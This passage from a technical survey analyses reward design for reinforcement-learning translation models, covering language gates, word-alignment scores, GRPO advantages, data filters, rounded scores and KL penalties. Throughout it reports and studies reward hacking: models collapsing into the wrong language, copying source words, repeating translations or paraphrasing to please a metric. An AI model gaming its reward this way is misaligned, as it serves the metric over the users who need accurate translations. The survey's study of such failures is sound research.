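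r(*x*, *y*) = −25, if *y* is in the wrong language

r(*x*, *y*) = MetricX(*x*, *y*) + 20 · F1(*x*, *y′*), otherwise

MetricX is negated here, so it runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). An output in the wrong language therefore gets the same reward as the worst possible translation in the right language. *y′* is the translation after a program masks any words from other languages.

To compute F1, a multilingual model called BGE-M3 first turns each word of the source and the translation into a vector. The program compares each source word with all the words of the translation and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. It then does the same in the other direction. Two words form a pair if their share is above 0.001 both ways. If there are A pairs, *m* source words and *n* words in the translation, then

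precision = A/*n*, recall = A/*m*, F1 = 2A/(*m* + *n*)

Suppose a ten-word source has a ten-word translation and nine words pair up. F1 is 18/20, or 0.90. If the model adds five words that match nothing in the source, precision falls and F1 drops to 18/25, or 0.72. If it instead leaves out three of the paired words, recall falls and F1 drops to 12/17, or 0.71. With a weight of 20, either change lowers the reward by nearly 4 points, slightly less than MetricX's penalty for a major error.

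An earlier paper, *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024), used word alignment to measure how much of the source each translation covers. It built preference pairs from these scores and trained on them with DPO to reduce omissions and invented content.

The alignment score rewards copying, because the best match for a source word is an exact copy of it. In preliminary experiments, WALAR's reward led to translations that mixed in words from the source language. The language identifier, GlotLID, often failed to detect them, probably because a Spanish sentence with a few English words is still mostly Spanish.

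Liu and colleagues therefore added MaskLID, a program that finds and masks such words before the language check and the alignment. A masked word can't form a pair, but the source word it copied still counts towards *m*. If all ten words of a translation would have paired up and the program masks one, F1 falls from 1 to 18/19, or about 0.95, and the translation loses about one point.

### What each part contributed

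Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX with and without the parts of this reward. The spBLEU and xCOMET columns are averages for translation out of the seven test languages. The version of xCOMET used here gives the minimum score to any output in the wrong language.

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (LLaMAX before training) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83 |
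| MetricX only | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX and language gate | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79 |
| full WALAR reward | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65 |
| human references | – | – | 0% | 62 |

The gate alone stopped the collapse. The drop from 92.43% to 3.96% may be slightly overstated, because GlotLID was used both for the gate during training and to measure the result afterwards. If the policy had learned to write text that GlotLID mislabels, the final figure would be too low. But spBLEU, which doesn't use GlotLID, also recovered most of its loss, so the improvement is real.

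With the gate alone, spBLEU was still more than three points lower than before training. Adding the alignment score raised it to 18.11 and brought the average length close to that of the references. Translation into the seven languages followed the same pattern: spBLEU was 18.81 before training, 13.71 with the gate alone and 20.87 with the full reward.

The gate alone had a slightly higher xCOMET score than the full reward in both directions, although Liu and colleagues say that the full reward was best on both metrics. Only the spBLEU and length results therefore support the alignment score.

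They blame the gate-only model's low spBLEU on over-translation. Its outputs were about a quarter longer than the references, but LLaMAX's original translations were even longer and had a higher spBLEU, so length can't be the whole explanation. The model probably also learned to paraphrase more freely, like the MT-R1-Zero model trained on COMETKiwi alone. Without a count of added content, we can't tell how much over-translation and paraphrasing each contributed.

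The full method also improved two other models, but by less. Average spBLEU across all test directions rose by 2.2 points for LLaMAX, 1.0 for Google's TranslateGemma-4B and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B. Human raters preferred LLaMAX's new translations to its old ones in both language pairs they compared.

### How much weight should alignment get?

The weight of 20 was chosen by comparing six values on separate validation data. This table shows MetricX as penalty points, so lower is better.

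| Weight of F1 | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 5.35 | 71.09 |

The best weight is 0 according to MetricX, 5 according to xCOMET and 20 according to spBLEU. The MetricX result means little, because with a weight of 0 the model trains on MetricX alone, apart from the gate.

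Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than the neural metrics. Because spBLEU uses fixed rules, it should be more reliable in languages for which learned metrics had little training data. Training also doesn't optimize it directly. These are good reasons to distrust the neural metrics here, but spBLEU isn't neutral either. A reward for matching words one by one favours literal translations, which may share more wording with the references.

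A weight of 5 gave about 80% of the gain in spBLEU and the best xCOMET score, so it would have been at least as defensible a choice as 20. At 25, spBLEU fell suddenly and all three metrics were worse than at 20, which suggests that optimizing for alignment had begun to harm translation quality. Human ratings of the models trained with weights of 5 and 20 would help to settle the choice, but the human comparison included only the final model and the original LLaMAX.

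### Selecting with the same reward

A good reward can also select training examples without online reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each source sentence from LLaMAX, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward, and fine-tuned the model on the selected translations. This is essentially one large round of RAFT.

| Training of LLaMAX | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
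| none | 17.27 | 64.97 | 7.42 |
| SFT on the best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | 6.70 |
| GRPO with the same reward | 19.49 | 71.34 | 5.40 |

GRPO had better averages than SFT on all three metrics, but the size of its lead varied. SFT achieved 70% of GRPO's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET and MetricX. SFT had a slightly higher spBLEU than GRPO for translation into English, Arabic and Hindi.

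GRPO may have improved meaning in ways that spBLEU can't detect, or it may have adapted further to what MetricX scores highly, since MetricX was part of its reward and resembles xCOMET. Probably both are true. Either way, selecting good samples once gives much of the benefit, with less opportunity for the model to learn new ways to exploit the reward.

### What a gate does to the other outputs

In GRPO, a rule that changes one output's reward also changes the advantages of all the other outputs in its group. The table uses the earlier example of three German translations and an overrated Dutch one. It shows the advantages with no gate, with a gate that sets the Dutch score to 0, and with a milder gate that sets it to 0.60.

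| Output | Original score | No gate | Gate at 0 | Gate at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.70 | −0.93 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| German | 0.72 | −0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| German | 0.74 | −0.19 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Dutch | 0.84 | 1.67 | −1.73 | −1.67 |

The gate at 0 makes the Dutch output less likely, as intended. But the German translations now have nearly equal advantages, so the update reinforces the worst of them almost as much as the best. The advantages of the best and worst differ by only 0.13. They would have differed by 2.83 if the fourth output had been another German translation with a score of 0.72.

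This happens because the zero makes the standard deviation about six times larger, and GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by it. A harsher penalty wouldn't discourage the Dutch output any more, because one outlier in a group of four can't have an advantage below −√3, or −1.73. It would only shrink the differences in advantage between the good translations.

The milder gate discourages the Dutch translation almost as strongly and still distinguishes between the German ones. A fixed value of 0.60 wouldn't suit every sentence, but a program could set the penalty slightly below the lowest acceptable score in each group. It could also exclude rejected outputs from the mean and standard deviation and give them a fixed negative advantage.

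The problem shrinks as the policy learns to use the right language, because fewer groups contain a rejected output. But if the 4.44% of outputs still in the wrong language after WALAR training were spread at random, about 30% of groups of eight would contain at least one. RAFT+ avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the candidates that pass.

### Language identifiers make mistakes too

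A language check depends on the accuracy of its language identifier. When the identifier rejects a correct translation, RAFT+ loses one candidate, but GRPO makes the model less likely to produce that translation. If the identifier rejects all eight outputs for a sentence, the model learns nothing from that sentence. If it rejects only some, the model learns to write in ways the identifier recognises.

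These mistakes are common for rare languages. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight language identifiers on it. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which falls when an identifier misses text in a language or wrongly labels other text as that language. GlotLID averaged 96.5 out of 100 on the clean sentences of FLORES+, an extended version of FLORES-200, but 68.6 on the web text.

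The two figures cover different sets of languages, and a model's translations are usually cleaner than web pages, so a gate's accuracy probably lies between the two figures. But Liu and colleagues tested their models on sentences from the FLORES family, where GlotLID does best. For many rare languages, GlotLID was trained mostly on religious texts, so it may do worse on translated news reports.

A general language model isn't an obvious replacement for GlotLID. On a sample covering 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID 90.0. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but a large model would still be much slower to run on every rollout.

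Closely related languages are even harder to tell apart, because some sentences are correct in both. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected 1,143 short sentences that annotators had accepted as both Portuguese and Galician. GlotLID labelled 97% of them Portuguese and 2% Galician. A policy that produced such sentences when translating into Galician would nearly always receive the −25 penalty, and could avoid it only by choosing words that Portuguese doesn't share. The bias should be weaker for longer sentences, which contain more clues to the language.

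Serbian in Latin script has a similar problem. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that GlotLID recognised between 4% and 32% of Serbian texts, depending on the dataset, because it confused them with Bosnian and Croatian. The paper's new identifier recognised between 31% and 54%. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) uses this new identifier as the language gate for the translation model MiLMMT-46.

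The language check could also accept Bosnian or Croatian labels when the target is Serbian. This would prevent many false alarms, but the policy could then switch between these languages without penalty.

### Varieties without a label

A language check can't enforce a variety that has no label of its own. Translation models usually have only one code for all of Catalan, including Valencian, the form spoken in the Valencian Community in Spain. A check for that code would accept standard Catalan when the user wants Valencian.

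*Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrero Castelló, 2026) shows how a reward can erase the Valencian variety. The study used no language gate. It measured how often a model chose the Valencian form in 35 word pairs, such as "hui" rather than "avui" for "today". The original model chose the Valencian form 3.2% of the time, and this rose to 41.0% after SFT on Valencian news.

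The next step was GRPO with a reward based on chrF and a classifier that estimates whether a human wrote the translation. The classifier was trained only on standard Catalan. The share of Valencian forms fell to 15.9%, and chrF, BLEU and COMET also fell. A second reward, without the classifier, kept the share at 36.2% and beat SFT on all the standard translation metrics.

The two runs also differed in length and amount of data, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. But it fits the change in word choice well, since the fine-tuned model always used the Valencian possessive "seua" and the model trained with the classifier used it only 45% of the time. A language identifier trained on standard Catalan could do similar damage if its errors depended on the same words.

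### Copied names and undetected errors

Copying is sometimes correct. A list of athletes' names, for example, should stay almost the same in translation from English into Spanish, but a copy penalty or a masking program may treat those names as foreign text. Names can also cause errors in language identification. Fedorova and colleagues give the example of a Serbian news article about Croatia, where the country's name can lead the identifier to choose the wrong language.

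In GRPO, the penalty for leaving a name untranslated cancels out if every output in the group does so. But if one output wrongly translates the name, it may avoid the penalty and get the highest reward. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping source sentences in which names made up more than 60% of the tokens, but only for four of their 22 source languages.

The second reward in the Valencian study subtracts 1 from the score of any output that repeats the Spanish source exactly. This rule is less likely to penalize names correctly kept within longer sentences, but the policy can avoid the penalty by changing one word. The study's first reward had no copy penalty, but the two rewards also differed in other ways, so we can't tell whether the penalty had any effect.

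Many serious errors break none of these rules. If a translation changes "the minister approved the plan" to "the minister rejected the plan", its language and length are still right. An alignment program may well pair "approved" with "rejected", because the two words occur in similar contexts. If it does, only the quality metric can lower the reward. He et al. acknowledge that RAFT+ doesn't address such hallucinations.

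WALAR's examples include errors of this kind. One Chinese sentence says the television programme *Shark Tank* refused to invest in a company. After training, LLaMAX translates the programme's name into French as "Entrepreneurs créatifs" and weakens "refused to invest" to "did not invest". A literal translation of the show's Chinese title can align well word for word and still be the wrong name.

The alignment score can also penalise good translations. An idiom often has no word-by-word equivalent, so a natural translation may have fewer aligned word pairs than a clumsy literal one. GRPO would then favour the literal version unless MetricX scored the natural one clearly higher.

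### Rules as new targets

A rule that adds to the reward can give the policy something new to exploit. Liu and colleagues added the alignment score to stop over-translation, but it encouraged copying, which they then needed masking to stop. Other researchers have added rules against repetition. *PEGRL* gives a total reward of −1 to outputs that repeat themselves excessively or don't end, and Ye and colleagues penalise repeated word sequences.

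The alignment formula may also reward repetition, because it counts pairs of words and one source word can belong to several pairs. If a ten-word source sentence aligns perfectly with a ten-word translation, F1 is 1. If the model writes the same translation twice, each source word can pair with both copies, which gives 20 pairs, 20 output words and an F1 of 40/30, or 1.33. With a weight of 20, the repetition would earn almost 7 extra points.

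LLaMAX's outputs stayed close to the references in length, so it evidently didn't learn to write each translation twice. The actual program may count each word only once, or the model may never have produced a double translation for GRPO to reinforce. The small Qwen model that wrote every translation twice under a MetricX reward would be a better test, but Liu and colleagues don't report training it with WALAR.

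## What do data filters and score thresholds contribute?

WALAR and RAFT+ change the reward for particular outputs. Researchers also choose which source sentences to train on, remove poor translation pairs before training, and round or cut off the metric's scores. They often say these choices make training more stable, which can mean that the model learns faster or that it is less likely to exploit the metric. The evidence for better learning is reasonable. There is little evidence on exploitation, and the clearest result is negative, since Liu and colleagues' LLaMAX model collapsed into the wrong language even though they had filtered its training data.

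### Choosing directions the model can learn

Liu and colleagues kept only translation directions with an spBLEU score between 1 and 20, to exclude those that were too easy or too hard. The model has less to gain on directions that score above 20, while on those below 1 nearly every output is useless, so a group of sampled translations rarely contains a good one to reinforce.

They also trained LLaMAX on all directions, using the full WALAR reward in both runs. The table shows averages for translation from and into the test languages.

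| Training data | spBLEU, out of | xCOMET, out of | spBLEU, into | xCOMET, into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (LLaMAX before training) | 15.73 | 65.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| all directions | 17.75 | 70.09 | 20.73 | 71.62 |
| filtered directions | 18.11 | 70.25 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The filter improved all four measures slightly. Without it, the model still achieved 85% of the spBLEU gain for translation out of the test languages and 93% of the gain for translation into them. Differences this small could also come from chance variation between training runs.

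The filter can't prevent hacking by itself, because the model that collapsed used it too. We don't know whether it reduces hacking at all, because Liu and colleagues didn't train on all directions with MetricX alone. It could even make hacking more likely, since it removes the strong directions, where outputs in the wrong language are probably rarest.

### Groups with nothing to teach

*Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* filters individual source sentences for MiLMMT-46. It starts with 263,982 sentences, samples a group of translations for each, and scores them with the training reward, which is the average of xCOMET and COMETKiwi, or 0 if the output is in the wrong language. It keeps a sentence if the scores of its translations have a mean between 0.30 and 0.95 and a standard deviation of at least 0.05. This leaves 31,572 sentences,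 or 12%.

The reason for the second condition is how GRPO computes advantages. Here are three invented groups of four translations:

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.800, 0.800, 0.800, 0.800 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| nearly equal | 0.796, 0.798, 0.800, 0.802 | 0.002 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| spread out | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

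A group whose translations all receive the same score takes as much computation to generate and score as any other, but all its advantages are zero. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that only the KL penalty then affects the update. Dropping such groups saves computation without losing any reward signal.

The nearly equal group can harm training. Suppose its scores equal the translations' true quality, and the metric adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The metric will then score the worst translation above the best about a third of the time. GRPO will still update the model as strongly as it does for the spread-out group, where errors of this size almost never change the order.

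Two studies of reinforcement learning outside translation analyse this effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise, and shows that dividing by the rewards' standard deviation amplifies the noise when differences in true quality are small. Removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but made little difference on mathematics problems, where answers were scored only as right or wrong.

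*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the average squared error of GRPO's update for one prompt:

error ≥ (1/K) · (σ²/V) · E‖s‖²

K is the number of outputs, σ² measures the noise in the reward, and V is the variance of the rewards. The last factor is the average squared size of the gradient of an output's log-probability. If the standard deviation of the rewards halves while the noise stays the same, the bound quadruples, and it would take four times as many outputs to bring it back down.

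*DuraS2ST* (2026) tested this kind of filter directly in speech translation, running GRPO twice with the same settings but different training prompts. One run removed prompts whose eight outputs had nearly equal rewards, then kept all the prompts of medium difficulty and a few easy ones. In Chinese–English translation, this run's reward rose faster and levelled off higher. This supports the claim that filtering makes training more efficient, but a higher reward doesn't rule out reward hacking. If the curves show each run's reward on its own training prompts, removing the hard prompts would also have raised the filtered run's curve without any extra learning.

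A filter applied once can't prevent the policy's outputs from becoming more alike later. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports that translation quality for Tibetan collapsed during long training, and attributes this to shrinking reward variance. The safeguard against dividing by tiny deviations was only 0.0001, too small to matter even for the nearly equal group above. A value close to the metric's typical error would have more effect.

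### Can the filter select the metric's mistakes?

The standard deviation of the scores doesn't show why they differ, so a filter that uses it can keep a sentence only because the metric scored a bad translation too high. In the earlier example, three German translations scored between 0.70 and 0.74 and a Dutch one scored 0.84. The standard deviation was 0.054, so this sentence would pass MiLMMT-46's threshold. If the Dutch output had been another German translation with a score of 0.72, the standard deviation would have been 0.014 and the filter would have dropped the sentence.

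With MiLMMT-46's language gate, the Dutch translation scores 0, so the sentence still passes the filter, but training now makes the Dutch output less likely. In a group of eight, a single zero is enough to pass the threshold if the mean is above 0.30, because the standard deviation is then at least 0.11. The filter therefore favours sentences that train the model to use the right language.

The filter also favours sentences whose translations the language identifier mislabels. If it labels one correct Malay translation as Indonesian, that translation gets a zero, which helps the sentence pass the filter.

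The gate doesn't stop reward exploits that are written in the right language. If seven translations of a sentence score 0.75 and an eighth, which contains an invented clause, scores 0.91, the standard deviation is 0.053. The sentence therefore passes the gate, and GRPO reinforces the invented clause.

Most large differences in score probably reflect quality, since a metric can more easily separate a good translation from a garbled one than rank two good ones. The lower limit of 0.30 on the mean may also help. Ibrahim and colleagues found that COMETKiwi and xCOMET give low scores even to professional translations in many rare languages, so the limit would remove some of the sentences on which these metrics are least reliable. It would also remove some of the languages that most need improvement.

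Nobody has measured the net result of these effects for MiLMMT-46. Its developers report no training run without the filter, and the model also had a language gate and a KL penalty, so its overall results can't show what the filter contributed. Having people judge samples from the kept and dropped groups could show in which group the metric makes more mistakes.

The selected training data are also very uneven across translation directions, with 2,205 sentences for English–Russian and only one for Spanish–English. The developers don't give the counts for each direction before filtering, so the imbalance may partly reflect the original data.

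### Removing bad translation pairs

Choosing parallel data by QE score changes what the model learns during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared three uses of COMET-QE, an early QE version of COMET: filtering data, providing a reward, and choosing among finished translations. Their model was T5-Large, which is older and smaller than most of the models discussed so far.

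The researchers started with 4.5 million English–German pairs and over 40 million English–French pairs from WMT. They ranked the pairs with COMET-QE and fine-tuned the model on larger and larger sets of the top-ranked ones. The best set sizes were 500,000 pairs for German and 300,000 for French. They then trained the model further with PPO. The table shows the results with COMET-QE as the reward.

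| Fine-tuning data | RL data | German BLEU | German COMET | German BLEURT | French BLEU | French COMET | French BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | none | 35.04 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 31.49 | 78.6 | 66.2 |
| filtered | none | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 80.5 | 68.1 |
| all | all | 34.21 | 85.6 | 74.8 | 35.50 | 82.2 | 68.0 |
| all | filtered | 35.48 | 85.7 | 74.5 | 35.90 | 82.3 | 68.0 |
| filtered | filtered | 35.96 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 36.25 | 82.4 | 68.1 |

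Filtering the fine-tuning data raised BLEURT, a metric used by neither the filter nor the reward, by 1.2 points for German and 1.9 for French. Random subsets didn't improve BLEURT, so the gain came from choosing better pairs rather than from using fewer.

Reinforcement learning after this filtered fine-tuning raised COMET by a further 1.2 and 1.9 points, but BLEURT didn't change for either language. COMET is closely related to the reward, so part of its rise may be metric interference.

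Filtering only the RL data had mixed effects. For German, BLEU rose by 1.3 points and BLEURT fell by 0.3. For French, all three scores hardly changed. This makes sense because a QE reward doesn't use the reference translations, so the filter affects only which source sentences the model sees at this stage.

Ramos and colleagues argue that good data make reinforcement learning less unstable. The German results slightly support this, since BLEU fell by 0.8 points when they used all the data for both stages and rose when they filtered it. But they didn't count cases of reward hacking, and a small drop in BLEU could also come from paraphrasing. No ablation isolates the filter's effect on reward hacking.

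The reranking results suggest that the model had little opportunity to exploit the reward in any case. Reranking kept the translation with the highest COMET-QE score out of 100 generated for each sentence. For German, this raised the COMET-QE score from 42.0 to 53.8, while reinforcement learning with PPO raised it only to 44.7. Reranking also lowered German BLEU from 35.45 to 31.46 but left BLEURT at 75.9. For French, it lowered BLEURT from 68.1 to 66.2. Strong enough selection for COMET-QE therefore did harm translation quality, but PPO stopped far short of that point.

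The training method may explain why. PPO used beam search, which looks for the most probable translations, instead of random sampling. A rare exploit seldom appears among those translations, so training has little chance to reinforce it.

A QE filter can also keep the pairs that do the most damage later. Data collected from the web often contain "translations" that are copies of the source or are in the wrong language. If the QE model scores these too highly, the filter will keep them, and supervised fine-tuning will teach the translation model to produce similar outputs. Reinforcement learning with the same QE model would then have more of these outputs to reinforce. Checking the language of each pair first would reduce this risk.

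### R1-T1's rounded scores

*R1-T1* changed the reward. An output gets 1 point for using the required format, plus a translation score that is based on COMET but is not the raw COMET score.

There are two possible reasons to threshold the COMET score instead of using it directly as a reward. First, the score can be negative. The COMET version used for evaluation predicts z-scores, and one of the tested models averaged −1.02 for English–Japanese. If a correctly formatted translation scores −1.2 and this is added to a format reward of 1, the total is −0.2, while an output with broken formatting might get 0. The model could then learn to break the format whenever it expects a bad translation. Second, a continuous score might make the updates unstable and slow down learning.

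They therefore used this reward for a COMET score *x*:

R(*x*) = 0, if *x* ≤ 0

R(*x*) = *x* rounded to three decimals, if *x* > 0

He et al. call this rounding discretization, but it can hardly have mattered, because it leaves a thousand levels between 0 and 1. It changes a positive score by at most 0.0005 and wouldn't change the scores in the nearly equal group at all. Tiny differences also already had tiny effects, because the update rule, as He et al. describe it, subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

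The cutoff at zero matters more, because it removes the model's incentive to break the format. But it also keeps the model from learning which of two very bad translations is less bad. This would mainly affect languages in which the model is weak.

He and colleagues evaluated the trained model only with COMET. On the six training languages, it averaged 0.626, compared with 0.525 after SFT on examples of reasoning and 0.623 after SFT without reasoning. On five other languages, the three averages were 0.521, 0.345 and 0.508. Reinforcement learning made up for the drop in scores from the reasoning examples, but improved little on ordinary SFT. Since COMET was also the reward, these scores can't show whether the model hacked the reward. They also didn't train a model on raw COMET scores, so the effects of the rounding and the cutoff are unknown.

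Rounding also can't correct a metric that scores the worse translation higher. Wang and colleagues criticise R1-T1's reward on these grounds, citing earlier evidence that COMET evaluates literature poorly. R1-T1 scored 0.322 on COMET for English–Chinese literature, far above the 0.179 of ordinary SFT, but by their argument this is weak evidence that it translates better.

### How coarse should a reward be?

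Ignoring small score differences loses little useful information if the metric can't rank the translations correctly anyway. *R3S* (2026) compared COMET's preferences with GPT-5's on 200 pairs of general translations and 200 pairs of translated mathematics problems. The two agreed on 59% of the general pairs and 46% of the mathematical ones. Guessing would give about 50% if there were no ties. In one example, COMET gave the higher score to a Korean translation that had turned a parallelogram into a quadrilateral, which changes the problem. GPT-5 also makes mistakes, so these figures don't measure COMET's accuracy exactly.

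But 59% is still better than chance, and the small improvements that a coarse reward discards add up over thousands of sentences. Fewer reward levels also don't necessarily mean less hacking. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 100-point scale with a 3-point one, their literary translation model drifted further into classical Chinese.

Rounding is also an unreliable way to remove noise. With two decimals, all four scores in the nearly equal group become 0.80, so GRPO ignores the group. If each score were 0.004 higher, three would round to 0.80 and one to 0.81. Rounding would then raise the top translation's advantage from 1.34 to 1.73, although the differences between the unrounded scores would be the same.

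A pass mark prevents division by a tiny standard deviation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that with rewards of only 0 or 1 and at most 16 outputs, any group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, calculates that in groups of eight the scaling then varies by a factor of at most 1.51. But the metric's noise would still decide the outcome near the mark. With a pass mark of 0.80 on COMET, for example, scores of 0.799 and 0.801 would become 0 and 1. Ignoring groups whose raw scores differ by less than the metric's usual error would avoid both problems.

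None of these methods would stop GRPO from reinforcing the Dutch translation, whose lead of 0.10 is much larger than the rounding steps. Capping the reward would stop it only if the cap were low enough. With a cap of 0.80, the Dutch translation's advantage falls only from 1.67 to 1.60. With a cap of 0.70, all four outputs get the same reward, so GRPO no longer reinforces the Dutch translation, but the model also stops learning which German translation is best.

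## Does keeping the model near its starting point prevent reward hacking?

Three methods limit how far training can move the policy from its starting model, which data filters and score thresholds don't do. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy diverges from the starting model, early stopping ends training before reward hacking gets worse, and weight averaging moves the finished model part of the way back. All three work best when hacked outputs are very different from anything the starting model would write. The best-documented exploit, answering in the wrong language, often doesn't meet this condition, because many starting models already do it occasionally.

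### What the penalty charges for

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the policy p and its starting model p₀, it is

KL(p ‖ p₀) = average of log [p(*y* | *x*) / p₀(*y* | *x*)] over outputs *y* sampled from p

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that are unlikely under the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence. The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

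The protection depends on the weight β. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that maximizes this objective is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose 1% of the starting model's outputs are in the wrong language, and the metric scores them 0.10 higher than correct translations. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy produces them 2.7% of the time. This share rises to 60% with β = 0.02 and 99.6% with β = 0.01. The penalty therefore keeps wrong-language outputs rare only if β is at least about as large as the metric's error.

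GRPO reduces the effect of a given weight because it divides the score differences by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example of three German translations and one Dutch one, the standard deviation was 0.054, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of about 0.0005 on the raw scores. The reduction is greatest in groups whose scores hardly differ.

### How GRPO estimates it

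GRPO estimates the divergence from the outputs it has already sampled. For each one, it computes

u = p₀(*y* | *x*) / p(*y* | *x*)

estimate = u − log u − 1

The estimate is zero when both models give the output the same probability, and positive otherwise. Over many outputs from the policy, u averages 1, so u − 1 averages zero, leaving the average of −log u, which is the KL divergence. Including u − 1 makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

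Suppose training has made an output so much more likely that log u is −20. Then u is almost zero and the estimate is about 19. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.19, which is small compared with the Dutch translation's advantage of 1.67.

The effect on the update is smaller still. Training follows the slope of the objective, and the slope of the estimate with respect to log p is 1 − u. At the first update on a batch, the total push on an output's log-probability is therefore

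A − β(1 − u)

For the Dutch translation this is 1.67 − 0.01, or 1.66. The penalty never reduces the push by more than β, however far the policy has moved towards an output. The penalty can push harder on outputs that have become less likely than they were at the start, because u is then greater than 1. But a collapsed policy rarely produces those outputs, so GRPO seldom applies that push.

Liu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both write the formula for whole outputs, while the objective for MiLMMT-46 averages the penalty over tokens. If the log ratio of −20 is spread evenly over 40 tokens, each token has a log ratio of −0.5 and an estimate of 0.107. The average is also 0.107, so a weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 0.001, compared with 0.19 when the formula is applied to the whole output.

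The textbook describes a third version, which subtracts β times the log ratio at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end. The same output would then lose 0.2 points of reward, twice the margin by which the Dutch translation outscored the best German one. A weight of 0.01 can therefore matter in one program and have almost no effect in another, so weights from different papers are hard to compare.

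### The wrong language is close by

Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.01 in all their runs, and it didn't prevent LLaMAX from collapsing into the wrong language when trained on MetricX alone. It may have slowed the collapse, but they didn't train a model on MetricX alone without the penalty for comparison.

The starting model helps to explain why. Before training, 7.67% of LLaMAX's outputs were already in the wrong language, and afterwards 92.43% were. If training had only changed how often the model chose each kind of output, and had done so evenly across sentences, the KL divergence would be

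0.9243 · log(0.9243/0.0767) + 0.0757 · log(0.0757/0.9233) ≈ 2.1

At a weight of 0.01, the penalty for this near-total collapse would be about 0.02. The real divergence was probably larger, because the wrong-language outputs were unlikely to be spread evenly and the model also changed in other ways. But the calculation shows that a policy can become useless without moving far by this measure.

Under the same assumption, each correct-language output would be about one-twelfth as likely as at the start. The penalty would push its log-probability up by 0.01 × 11.2, or 0.11. If the metric scored it below seven equally rated wrong-language outputs, its advantage would be −2.65, so the update would still make it less likely.

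The per-token penalty may be weaker for this exploit than for others. Once a translation has begun in Dutch, the starting model would probably continue in Dutch too, so the trained model would differ from it mostly in the first word or two. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes this difference.

A KL penalty should work better against outputs that the starting model almost never produces. The German hotel review that Yan and colleagues' BLEURT-trained model gave as a translation of unrelated sentences is probably such an output, since a reasonable translator would give it a tiny probability for most source sentences. But nobody has tested whether a penalty prevents that collapse.

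The penalty also applies to changes that improve the translation. If the starting model translates badly, as NLLB did for Czech–Ukrainian, a much better translation may be further from its usual output than a fluent sentence in the wrong language.

### What happens when the weight changes

Feng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter MT-R1-Zero with the COMETKiwi reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They compared penalty weights of 0.01 and 0, and ran the experiment three times. Without the penalty, responses first became shorter, then varied in length and tended to grow. The penalty kept the length more stable but had little effect on the COMETKiwi gain.

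We can't conclude much about reward hacking from this comparison. The responses consist largely of reasoning, so their length is weak evidence about the translations. COMETKiwi was the reward, so a policy that exploited it would also score well on it. The model trained without the penalty lost eight BLEU points on English–Chinese. A smaller loss in the runs with the penalty would show that it at least limits rewording, but the paper doesn't give BLEU scores for those runs.

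Ye and colleagues tried six weights with a reward that combined BLEU and COMET. The table gives averages for the types of text the model was trained on.

| KL weight | BLEU | COMET | COMETKiwi | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.07 | 82.35 | 81.20 | 130 |
| 0.001 | 30.58 | 82.52 | 81.21 | 278 |
| 0.005 | 30.79 | 82.48 | 81.28 | 273 |
| 0.01 | 30.37 | 82.49 | 81.40 | 282 |
| 0.02 | 30.24 | 82.37 | 81.29 | 254 |
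| 0.05 | 29.71 | 82.23 | 81.24 | 275 |

The scores barely support their conclusion that a moderate penalty suppresses degenerate behaviour. The best BLEU score is only 0.72 points above the score without a penalty, and the largest penalty weight gives a lower BLEU score than no penalty. COMET and COMETKiwi vary by at most 0.3 points. The BLEU part of the reward may also have prevented most hacking by itself, leaving little for the penalty to prevent.

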